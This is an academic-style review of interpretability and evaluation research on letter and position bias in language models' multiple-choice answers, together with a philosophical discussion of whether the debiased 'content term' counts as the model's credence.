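Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, on six MMLU subjects in which it did well. A smaller 7-billion-parameter version got 26% when answering by letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when they scored the option texts instead. It seemed to have some of the knowledge without being able to match it to letters.

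Of the 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward layers in Chinchilla, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Copying the outputs of all 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another made the model mostly give the letter that was correct for the first question.

The strongest of the 45 heads, in layer 40, is a *correct letter head*. From the last token, such heads attend to the letter that labels the right option and raise its logit. They learn which option is right from other heads, especially one in layer 24 that attends to the text of the correct option. We would expect this sequence if the model really separated choosing an option from producing its letter, but Lieberum and colleagues call their evidence for the earlier part preliminary.

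The correct letter heads seem to identify the answer's label partly by its position in the list and partly by the particular letter. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the mechanism these heads use to match answers to letters to three dimensions, without losing performance when the options were labelled A to D. When the labels were random capital letters, the same reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were numbers, the heads contributed almost nothing, though Chinchilla did badly with numbers anyway.

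Some other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, and most of the 13 feed-forward layers helped with only one or two letters. These components could be a source of letter preference. But the researchers recorded only the correct letter's logit, so a layer that always raises A would look the same as one that raises A only when A is correct.

### Where the answer letter appears

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* extended this work to three open models and several tasks. In one task the prompt gives the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), so the model only has to find the right letter. The researchers asked each question twice with the correct option under different letters, then copied the last token's vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

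In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the vector at layer 24 switched the answer to the other letter. A single attention head in that layer caused the switch. Later layers mainly raised the chosen letter's probability, using one to four of the 32 heads in each layer. The important layers were largely the same across tasks but differed between models.

When the researchers changed the labels from letters to numbers and left the correct option on the same line, the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's position and layer 29 the symbol there. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same, switching at layer 23 of 28. A model can therefore assign probability to certain letters internally regardless of the options' content,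 much as a letter prior would.

The patching experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly in both arrangements. Any letter preference was too weak to change the answer on those questions, so the results are weaker evidence about questions where the model's answer changes with the arrangement.

### Choosing a line before choosing a letter

Both of these studies concentrated on the last token, by which point a model may already have chosen an option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked earlier in the prompt. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a model's internal vectors, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, which comes before "Answer:" in the prompt.

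Wong and colleagues tested whether the probe was detecting a line or a letter by shuffling the letters while keeping the option texts in place, without retraining the probe. At the line break, the probe still identified the winning line but no longer the letter, while in the late layers, just before the answer, the reverse was true. They conclude that the models select an option first and then look up its symbol, and they report that patching experiments support this.

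This is the clearest evidence for two steps, but the first step produces a position in the list. A preference for the first line could therefore enter while the model is comparing the contents, and a preference for the symbol A could enter later. The letters also play some role in the first step. Shuffling them substantially changed how Qwen3-8B represented the option labels, though it had less effect on Llama.

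Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a different arrangement in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave models from four open families factual questions preceded by either a neutral sentence or a misleading passage, and kept the questions on which the passage changed a correct answer to the wrong one it promoted. They then copied single components' outputs from the neutral run into the misleading one. In each model, one or a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the correct option's probability.

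These heads copy the identity of whichever option they attend to rather than working out the answer, and the misleading passage works mainly by redirecting their attention. Before the heads act, the option tokens already carry a code identifying their option. When the options are listed in order from A to D, that code could represent either the letter or the position. Either way, these models code every option before selecting one, so it is too simple to say that they evaluate the options first and attach a letter afterwards. The early coding doesn't show that the evaluation itself depends on the letter.

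The choice of option symbols can affect how clearly a model selects an option. In models that answer questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified attention heads that attend to the option symbols and copy them. Accuracy was higher with sets of symbols for which these heads favoured one option more decisively.

### Removing biased components

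If separate components produce a model's letter preference, researchers should be able to remove them without harming the model's evaluation of the options. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* describes an early attempt by Li and Gao in 2024, who greatly reduced GPT-2's preference for A by changing a single vector in its feed-forward layers.

*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found two sources of the preference for A in Llama 2 7B. Some feed-forward vectors favoured the letter A, and an attention head still favoured the first option after the researchers reordered the options. Their method searches for components that favour some labels over others by nearly the same amount on every question, then switches them off. Such a component would act like a fixed letter prior, so removing it should have the same effect as dividing by that prior, apart from its effects on later layers.

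The table gives accuracy, in per cent, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Llama 2 7B | Unedited | Feed-forward vectors removed | Attention heads removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 51.9 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| MMLU | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

Most of the gain came from the attention heads. Removing heads that the method often identified as biased across tasks still raised MMLU accuracy to 44.2%, so some of the preference is shared between tasks. For the 13-billion-parameter version, removing both kinds of component raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points on either benchmark. With the smaller model, contextual calibration, which corrects only the output, also reached 53.1% on ARC, and it reached 43.7% on MMLU.

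*Bias Node Pruning*, which Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, proposed, changes only the matrix that turns the last token's final vector into logits:

1. Ask a question with its options in different orders. Average the model's internal vectors over the orders it answers wrongly, and subtract the average over those it answers correctly.
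2. Average these differences over 32 questions to get a bias vector b.
3. Score each row i of the output matrix W by multiplying bᵢ by the sum of the row's weights.
4. Set the rows with the highest scores to zero.

Choi and colleagues removed 32 rows each from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 128 from Bloomz-7b1, which amounts to ignoring that many entries of the final vector. They report removing 0.002% of the weights. That looks too low for Llama-3, where 32 rows of about 128,000 weights each make up roughly 0.05% of the model.

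They measured bias by comparing how often each letter is correct, pᵢ, with how often the model chooses it, qᵢ:

CKLD = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero when the two distributions match. Each cell gives the value before and after pruning.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | CKLD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ARC-Challenge | 52.3 → 56.7 | 0.494 → 0.302 |
| Llama-3, MMLU-Redux | 41.8 → 43.1 | 0.589 → 0.501 |
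| Llama-3, CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 66.6 | 0.095 → 0.074 |
| Bloomz, ARC-Challenge | 43.9 → 46.8 | 0.283 → 0.191 |
| Bloomz, MMLU-Redux | 28.0 → 31.0 | 0.661 → 0.326 |
| Bloomz, CommonsenseQA | 58.5 → 61.4 | 0.136 → 0.083 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 67.2 | 0.040 → 0.040 |
| Mistral, MMLU-Redux | 46.4 → 46.4 | 0.186 → 0.186 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 63.6 → 63.7 | 0.042 → 0.041 |

Pruning reduced bias and raised accuracy for Llama-3 and Bloomz but had almost no effect on Mistral. The bias vector also transferred between benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a vector from ARC-Challenge lowered Llama-3's CKLD by 36%, compared with 22% for CommonsenseQA's own vector.

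The method may not isolate a letter preference. The bias vector contains anything that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, including uncertainty. The score in step 3 sums a row's effect on every token in the vocabulary, but a change that is the same for all tokens doesn't affect the softmax output, so a high score doesn't mean that a row favours one letter over another.

Part of Llama-3's bias may also come from the readout. Choi and colleagues added the logits for each letter with and without a space before it, which multiplies the two probabilities instead of adding them. When they matched the model's written reply to the option texts instead, the unpruned Llama-3 scored 65.7% on ARC-Challenge with a CKLD of 0.007, much better than the pruned model's result from the logits.

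*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar edit to *reward models*, which score answers instead of writing them. Removing the direction that a probe had identified made the scores of three reward models depend less on the correct answer's position.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* studies models that write multiple-choice questions. Before a model had written any options, a probe could predict the correct answer's position better than chance from the model's internal vectors for the question text. Adding a vector that pointed from A towards B moved the answer to B in just over 22% of 200 cases. A model can therefore have a position preference before there is any option content to evaluate, at least when it is writing the question.

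### What accuracy shows after an edit

The pruning results are evidence that a model's letter preference is partly separable from its evaluation of the options' content. If the same components produced both, deleting them should make the model less accurate even as it used the letters more evenly. Instead, accuracy rose for Llama-3 and Bloomz. The separation is only partial because much of the bias remained, perhaps in components that the model also needs to evaluate the options.

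Accuracy can rise even if an edit that removes the letter preference also damages the model's evaluation of the options. If removing the preference adds six points and the damage subtracts two, accuracy still rises by four. A better test would average each option's probability over all orderings, then compare accuracy before and after the edit. Averaging already removes most of the benefit of correcting a letter preference, so a drop in this accuracy would point to damage to the evaluation.

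Activation patching has a similar problem, because the effect it measures for one component also includes that component's interactions with others (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*). In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others. Under the factorization, letter and content don't interact in the logits, so patching one component at a time is a weak test of it.

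### Evaluations that depend on reading order

Even if a model attaches the letter late, its evaluation of the options' contents may already depend on their order. In these models, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for the first option can't reflect the other options, while the vectors for the last option can reflect all of them.

Wong and colleagues found signs of such an influence. For example, the vectors at the letter C differed depending on whether option B was correct. In both models, the vectors for the first option also differed from the rest, possibly because there was no earlier option to compare it with.

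Lieberum and colleagues describe how an attention head could find the correct letter using information from the text before each letter. The head would not attend to any letter that comes after the correct option and, among the rest, would attend most to the letter with the most wrong options before it. If C is correct, the head does not attend to D, and it attends more to C than to A or B because two wrong options precede C. They think one of Chinchilla's heads may do something like this. Such a head would identify the correct option and its letter in a single step.

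A two-step model can also depend on option order. If it scores options partly by comparing them with their neighbours, the content term would change with the ordering, even though probes would still find the line before the letter and pruning might remove a preference for A. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe that scores each option at the end of its line. Comparing the probe's scores for the same option on different lines would show whether the options above it had changed the evaluation.

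## Whether the content term is a credence

Even if researchers could remove a model's letter preference perfectly, it would take a further argument to show that what remains is a credence. Zheng and colleagues call the content term the model's "true belief about the option content" while explaining their equation. Read literally, the phrase relies on an argument like this:

1. The model's answer probabilities factor into a letter prior and a content term.
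2. The content term is the same in every ordering of the options.
3. A quantity that stays the same across orderings, depends on the options' content and guides the model's answers is a degree of belief.
4. The content term is therefore the model's degree of belief about the options.

Zheng and colleagues assume the first two premises to derive PriDe but neither state nor defend the third. They may have meant only that the content term is the part of the output that doesn't depend on the letters. That weaker claim requires only the first two premises, but it doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

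The evidence supports the first two premises only roughly, because PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged. The third premise could be false even for a model whose answers factor exactly.

### What a stable number can come from

A content term's stability is weak evidence that the term is a credence if the evaluator's method produces that stability, as averaging over all orderings does. The evidence is better if the term comes out the same in each ordering separately.

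But a system without beliefs can pass that test too. A short program could weight each option by its number of letters, then multiply the weight by a fixed preference for A. On the radiator question, its content term would be 0.17 for "heat", 0.21 each for "light" and "solar", and 0.42 for "electrical". The factorization would hold exactly, and the content term would depend only on the options' text and help determine the answer, even though the program doesn't believe that radiators give off electrical energy.

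Requiring the content term to be accurate would exclude this program, but not one that ranks options by how often their names appear in print. The second program would do well on any quiz whose correct answers tend to be famous. Language models also favour well-known names, and PriDe leaves that preference in the content term.

The third premise also requires the quantity to guide the model's answers. The content term can't do this, because an evaluator calculates it from those answers. At most, it could reflect an internal state that guides the answers. Wong and colleagues' probes, which found the winning option in a model's middle layers, are some evidence for such a state. But they show only which option wins, and a credence also needs a strength.

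Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like internal representation. Roughly, it should track the truth (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). Stability across orderings of the answer options is only a small part of coherence.

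*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) bears on the last criterion, as its title indicates. In one of its measures, a model rates an answer it has already given on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This rating is a different measure from the content term, so evidence that one guides behaviour is not necessarily evidence that the other does.

### Rewording, negation and written answers

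Moving an option to another line is one of many changes that leave a claim the same. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a model can give different probabilities when asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Treating either wording as the measure of the model's credence would be arbitrary. They add that pooling several wordings might help, but that we would need a separate reason to expect the pooled number to measure a credence. A number pooled over orderings would need the same justification.

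Negation is a stricter test, because a credence of 0.7 in a claim should go with a credence of 0.3 in its denial. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide what a medical study had found. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not.

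The table compares Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. It shows how far, on average, the two answers in each pair were from adding up to one.

| System | Average distance from one | Pairs more than 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probabilities | 0.293 | 66.5% |
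| Qwen3.8-27B, probabilities stated in writing | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% |

In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its denial. The problem was no smaller where the model was more confident. Asking for a written probability helped, but the numbers were still often incoherent. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Freedman and Toni that likewise found that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability.

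Changing the question's format can also change the answer. Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question and a choice among all three labels. Choi and colleagues found a 13-point gap between Llama-3-8B's letters and its written replies on ARC-Challenge, so the two differed on at least 13% of the questions. Reordering the options can't show which of the two, if either, reflects what the model believes.

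A belief should also survive contact with the model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this with probes that estimate whether a model internally treats a statement as true, false or neither. The *graded stability* of a belief P is

γ(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

x is any other statement that the model doesn't treat as false, Pr(P | x) is the estimated probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but its belief about Oslo is less stable if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

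Dies and colleagues found that, across 12 models, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more on average than more stable beliefs of similar probability when a user repeatedly challenged them. This is evidence for belief-like structure inside the models, although it depends on probes that the researchers trained on labelled statements. Reordering the answer options tests much less, because it presents no new claim to the model.

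### What happens when the list changes

The content terms for a question always sum to one over the listed options, even if all of them are wrong. At most, then, a content term is a *conditional credence*, the model's degree of belief in an option given that one of the listed options is right. If u(k) is the model's unconditional credence in option k, and no two options can be right together, the content term for a list S should be

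c(k | S) = u(k) / Σⱼ u(j)

where the sum runs over the options in S. With two options, credences of 0.60 and 0.20 give content terms of 0.75 and 0.25, but so do credences of 0.06 and 0.02. The content term can't distinguish a model that is fairly sure of "heat" from one that considers both options very unlikely.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and similar models on answer lists with every correct option removed. The models' average confidence in their chosen option was still between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the dataset. When the list included "none of the above", the models chose it for at least 93% of lists made up of random options. On questions about European human rights cases that kept their original wrong options, they chose it only 7 to 37% of the time.

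Adding "none of the above" therefore doesn't reliably turn a conditional credence into an unconditional one. The option's wording also affects performance. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), GPT-4o's score on such questions ranged from 0.376 with "Answer not found" to 0.494 with a phrase stating that no option was correct.

The formula also predicts that adding an option will lower the content terms of the others but keep the ratio between any two of them the same, because u doesn't depend on the list. Choice theorists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It follows from the choice axiom of R. Duncan Luce, who also proposed the biased choice model.

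A constructed model shows how this prediction can fail even when the factorization holds. The model starts with support scores of 7 for "heat", 4 for "light" and 2 for "electrical". It subtracts half the lowest score on the list from every option's score, then multiplies each result by a fixed letter prior. With only "heat" and "light" on the list, it subtracts 2, leaving weights of 5 and 2. When "electrical" is added, it subtracts 1, leaving weights of 6, 3 and 1.

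| List | "Heat" | "Light" | "Electrical" | Odds of "heat" against "light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.71 | 0.29 | – | 2.5 to 1 |
| Three options | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 |
| Three options, if credences were fixed | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.5 to 1 |

The lowest score doesn't depend on the order of the list, so each list has a content term that is the same in every ordering. But if the model's credences in "heat" and "light" were fixed, their ratio couldn't be both 2.5 and 2. The model makes a new comparison for each list, and reordering can't reveal this because every ordering contains the same options.

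### How much the odds shift in practice

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this prediction on Jev with almost 300,000 calls. They had it classify bank customers' requests, other user requests and news stories. For each text, they measured the log-odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. They averaged over both orders of the original two labels, so a simple preference for the label listed first can't explain the shifts in log-odds.

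| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds on the two sets of user requests |
|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 |

These are root-mean-square shifts after correction for random variation between identical calls. A shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by about 1.7. Even an unrelated label that took at most 0.1% of the probability changed the odds. The researchers also added as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call, and the probabilities hardly changed. The effect therefore came from the list of options, not from the longer input.

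Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model that read the whole list before the researchers scored the label names, was much less stable. One added label shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, which changes the odds by a factor of two to three. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) reports shifts of 0.24 to 2.07 per doubling of the number of options in Laya, a small open model that also gives each option a probability. Neither study used answer letters, so neither measures PriDe's content term directly. But both cover models that read the options together, as a model does in a lettered prompt.

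Removing an option can have similar effects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might assign 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, these might become 75% and 15%, so the odds between them fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

A defender of the credence reading can reply that the list of options is sometimes evidence about the answer. An exam candidate may learn something from the examiner's choice of wrong answers, and a new label can narrow the meaning of the label beside it. This could explain some of the shift from adding similar labels, but it doesn't explain well the shift from adding a news topic to the options for a question about banking.

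An option and its paraphrase are right or wrong together, so when a paraphrase of the wrong option is added, a model with consistent credences should split the wrong label's probability between the two versions and leave the correct label's probability unchanged. Jev came close to this, lowering the correct label only from 0.656 to 0.640. If the odds between the original two labels had stayed fixed, the correct label would have fallen to about 0.49. Because consistent credences require the odds to change in this case, only the shifts from adding distinct options count against the credence reading.

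Scoring each option separately removes the dependence on the list. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each label, adding labels changed the log ratio of its "yes" probabilities by at most 0.02. But the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list. The "yes" probabilities were therefore a worse guide to the right answer, even though they behaved more like fixed credences. Jev may answer better from a list because the other labels help it interpret each one.

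Calibration also depends on the number of answer options. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that confidence fell faster than accuracy as the number increased, so most models looked better calibrated on questions with many options. Good calibration on four-option questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's credence outside that format.

### From token probabilities to propositions

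Keeling and Street ask what could connect a token's probability to a credence. They think researchers who speak of a model's confidence mean it literally, as a mental state that helps explain what the model does. They find it plausible that language models have such states but think the evidence is inconclusive. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting something other than belief, such as a desire that happens to correlate with truth.

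They then consider three *bridge principles* for a question of the form "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?":

- The credence is the probability of "Yes". This ignores other ways of agreeing, such as "sure".
- The credence is the total probability of all the words that mean yes. But some probability always goes to irrelevant words, so the credences in a claim and its denial would not sum to one.
- The credence is the total for "yes" words divided by the total for "yes" and "no" words together. This ignores "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

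The first-token readout follows the third principle, with letters in place of "yes" and "no", so it also drops any expression of doubt, and dividing by a letter prior doesn't restore it.

A further difficulty is that the content term depends on temperature. Keeling and Street argue that a user's setting can't change what a model believes, so they suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1. The factorization doesn't favor any temperature, because it holds equally well at all of them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, for example, changes a content term of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 to 0.35, 0.39 and 0.26, and both versions are equally stable across orderings. The temperature that best calibrates a model often isn't 1, so its credence could be the content term at either the training temperature or the calibrating one.

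Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a definition very close to the third principle. To find a model's credence in a proposition p, they ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, as(p), and all that dissent, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

They deliberately leave out replies such as "I am quite sure" because such a reply reports the model's confidence, and whether that report matches the model's actual credence should remain an open question. Keeling and Street see the same omission as arbitrary, so the dispute is about whether "probably" is a weak form of assent or a comment about the assent.

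The definition doesn't require a model's credences to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm that a believer can violate, and they support it with an argument from accuracy for models that aim at truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in both p and its denial. Whichever is true, the sum of the squared errors is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Credences of 0.5 in both would give 0.50, so the model could be more accurate without knowing which is true. On this view, Qwen's incoherent answers show that it is irrational, but they don't show that it lacks credences.

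This position gives the content term limited support because it defines credence through yes/no questions, and Jev's answers to those differed from its answers when choosing among the same labels. The definition also doesn't correct for a preference between the words "yes" and "no". On bAbI, where Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers 91% of the time, it would count that preference as strength of belief. Anyone using the definition would need debiasing like PriDe's and a reason to treat the corrected number as the credence.

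Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, because its internal states succeed by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this. Zheng and colleagues applied PriDe to llama-2-70B, which was trained only to predict text, and to its chat version. Both models have a content term, but on this view only the chat version could have a credence, so having a content term isn't sufficient for having a credence.

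Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give another reason to distrust token probabilities. They argue that a model trained to imitate text should have a different output distribution from one trained to choose the best response. Suppose the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being right and B 40%. A model trained to choose the best letter should always answer A, so its probability for A should approach 1, even though a reasonable credence is 0.6. Dividing out the letter prior wouldn't help, because the difference doesn't come from a letter preference. Wagner and Abend recommend that models state probabilities as part of their answers. That avoids the ambiguity, but in Li and colleagues' test the stated probabilities were not fully coherent either.

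### Discounting response bias in people and models

Having to calculate the content term doesn't count against its being a credence. Psychologists also separate what people perceive from how readily they give a certain response, as in the biased choice model. If a witness says "yes" too easily, we allow for that habit and still take the witness to have beliefs. An *interpretationist* can likewise allow for a language model's letter preferences and still take the model to have beliefs.

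*AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes interpretationism to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On their view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. A model would therefore have a set of credences if attributing them to it, along with a letter preference, made good sense of its behaviour, and we wouldn't need to find a number stored inside it.

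The reply also helps with negation. Suppose a model says "yes" to a statement with a probability of 0.40 and to its denial with a probability of 0.10. A preference for "no" that lowers both log-odds by 1.30 could explain why these don't sum to one. Without it, the probabilities would be 0.71 for the statement and 0.29 for its denial. Qwen might therefore have coherent credences that a response bias hides in Li and colleagues' results.

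However, for any two such probabilities there is a preference and a credence that fit them, just as there is a letter prior and a content term that fit any two-option question. The interpretation is testable only when the same preference has to fit many answers. In Li and colleagues' data, Qwen gave too little probability to statements that covered two of the three labels, whether they contained "not" or named both labels. If a general preference for "no" caused this, it would also lower the log-odds of the single-label statements by the same amount.

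Human beliefs are often incoherent too. *Support theory*, an account of how people judge probability, predicts that their estimates for three or more exhaustive possibilities will sum to more than one. Jev's three single-label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. People's choices also shift when someone adds a similar or clearly inferior option. If belief required perfect coherence, people would have no beliefs either. Some models may be more coherent than people, since Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial summed almost exactly to one.

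These comparisons lower the standard for coherence, but answers to one question format still aren't enough to count the content term as a credence. We attribute beliefs to people because the same beliefs explain what they say, how they reason and what they do. A content term from lettered questions explains only how a model answers lettered questions. An interpretationist therefore has reason to want the other tests as well.

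Versions of the view also differ on what evidence an interpreter may use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's approach with that of the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to derive a system's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about it. On Lewis's version, an interpreter can use evidence about attention heads and internal vectors as well as the model's answers. If the answers fitted fixed credences but the internal evidence showed that the model made a new comparison for every list of options, that would be a reason to prefer another interpretation.

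### When the orderings disagree

Discounting a letter preference doesn't always leave a single number, because the content term can still differ between orderings. It did in the constructed example where option y looked better when it came directly after option x.

One response is to treat the credence as *imprecise* and represent it with a range of numbers. The credence in x would be between 0.36 and 0.46, and the credence in y between 0.39 and 0.48. The model would consider the third option, z, less likely than either, since this holds in every ordering, but it would have no settled view on whether x or y is more likely. This keeps what is common to all the orderings and avoids the false precision of an average.

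However, the range depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses. Four orderings may give a narrower range than 24, and rewording the question may widen it further, with no obvious point at which to stop adding prompts. Each prompt also yields a precise number. A person with an imprecise credence may be undecided each time someone asks, whereas the model may give a definite answer each time and change it when the order changes.

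*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) takes a related approach, treating a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as a single coherent view. It measures how consistent the model's answers are across contexts and interprets this consistency as a kind of credibility. The mixture describes the disagreement among views without requiring any one number to be the model's credence. The average of the views could still be calculated, but it needn't match any view that appears in the model's answers.

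A more sceptical response is that the model has no credence where the orderings disagree. On this view, the model constructs an answer when prompted and constructs a different one when the options are reordered. This is most convincing when the most probable option changes with the ordering even after a correction that fits the question well. It is less convincing when the same option always leads and only its probability varies, because people's estimates also fluctuate.

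The sceptic can apply this argument to only some questions. A model could have a credence about radiators and none about a difficult legal case. gpt-6.1-sol rarely changed its answers on MMLU when the options were reordered, so disagreement between orderings gives the sceptic little evidence about that model. However, consistent one-letter answers don't show that its probabilities would pass the tests with negation or added options.

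### Results that would favour each position

A good test would ask a model about the same facts in several formats and check whether one set of credences predicts all the answers. Two-option questions are useful for this, although a single one can't test the factorization. If the content odds are 3 to 1 for "heat" against "light" and 2 to 1 for "light" against "solar", fixed credences imply odds of 6 to 1 for "heat" against "solar". The evaluator can ask each pair in both orders to remove the letter preference, then check whether the odds for the third pair match those implied by the first two.

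Khan and colleagues similarly used Laya's answers about pairs of options to predict its answers to longer lists. The predictions came within 4.7 percentage points of its accuracy but missed its probabilities by 9 to 23 points. Pairwise comparisons can therefore explain much of a model's accuracy without correctly predicting its confidence.

| Position | Results that would favour it | Evidence so far |
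|---|---|---|
| The content term is a conditional credence | The odds between two options stay the same when unrelated options join the list, and agree with separate yes/no answers | Against it in Jev, Laya and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, though not yet tested with letters |
| Assent to yes/no questions defines credence | Yes/no probabilities survive rewording and predict what the model writes and does | Jev's yes/no scores hardly depend on other options, but they choose less accurately than a list and are not fully coherent |
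| Credence is what remains after discounting bias | One fixed bias and one set of credences predict answers in formats that the evaluator did not use to estimate them | A shared letter preference exists, but one global correction leaves most flips in place |
| Credence is imprecise | The range across orderings and wordings levels off as the evaluator adds more, and the model hedges or declines to answer where it is wide | Flips concentrate on questions where the two leading options are close |
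| There is no credence on some questions | The leading option still depends on the ordering after a correction fitted to that question | Many flips remain after a global correction, but researchers have not separated the possible causes |

If two of these accounts predicted the answers equally well, Keeling and Street's doubt would remain, but evidence from inside the model could help. If a single internal quantity for "heat" stayed the same across orderings, wordings and lists, and altering it changed the model's answers in all of them, that would be much better evidence for a credence than any content term calculated from one list.
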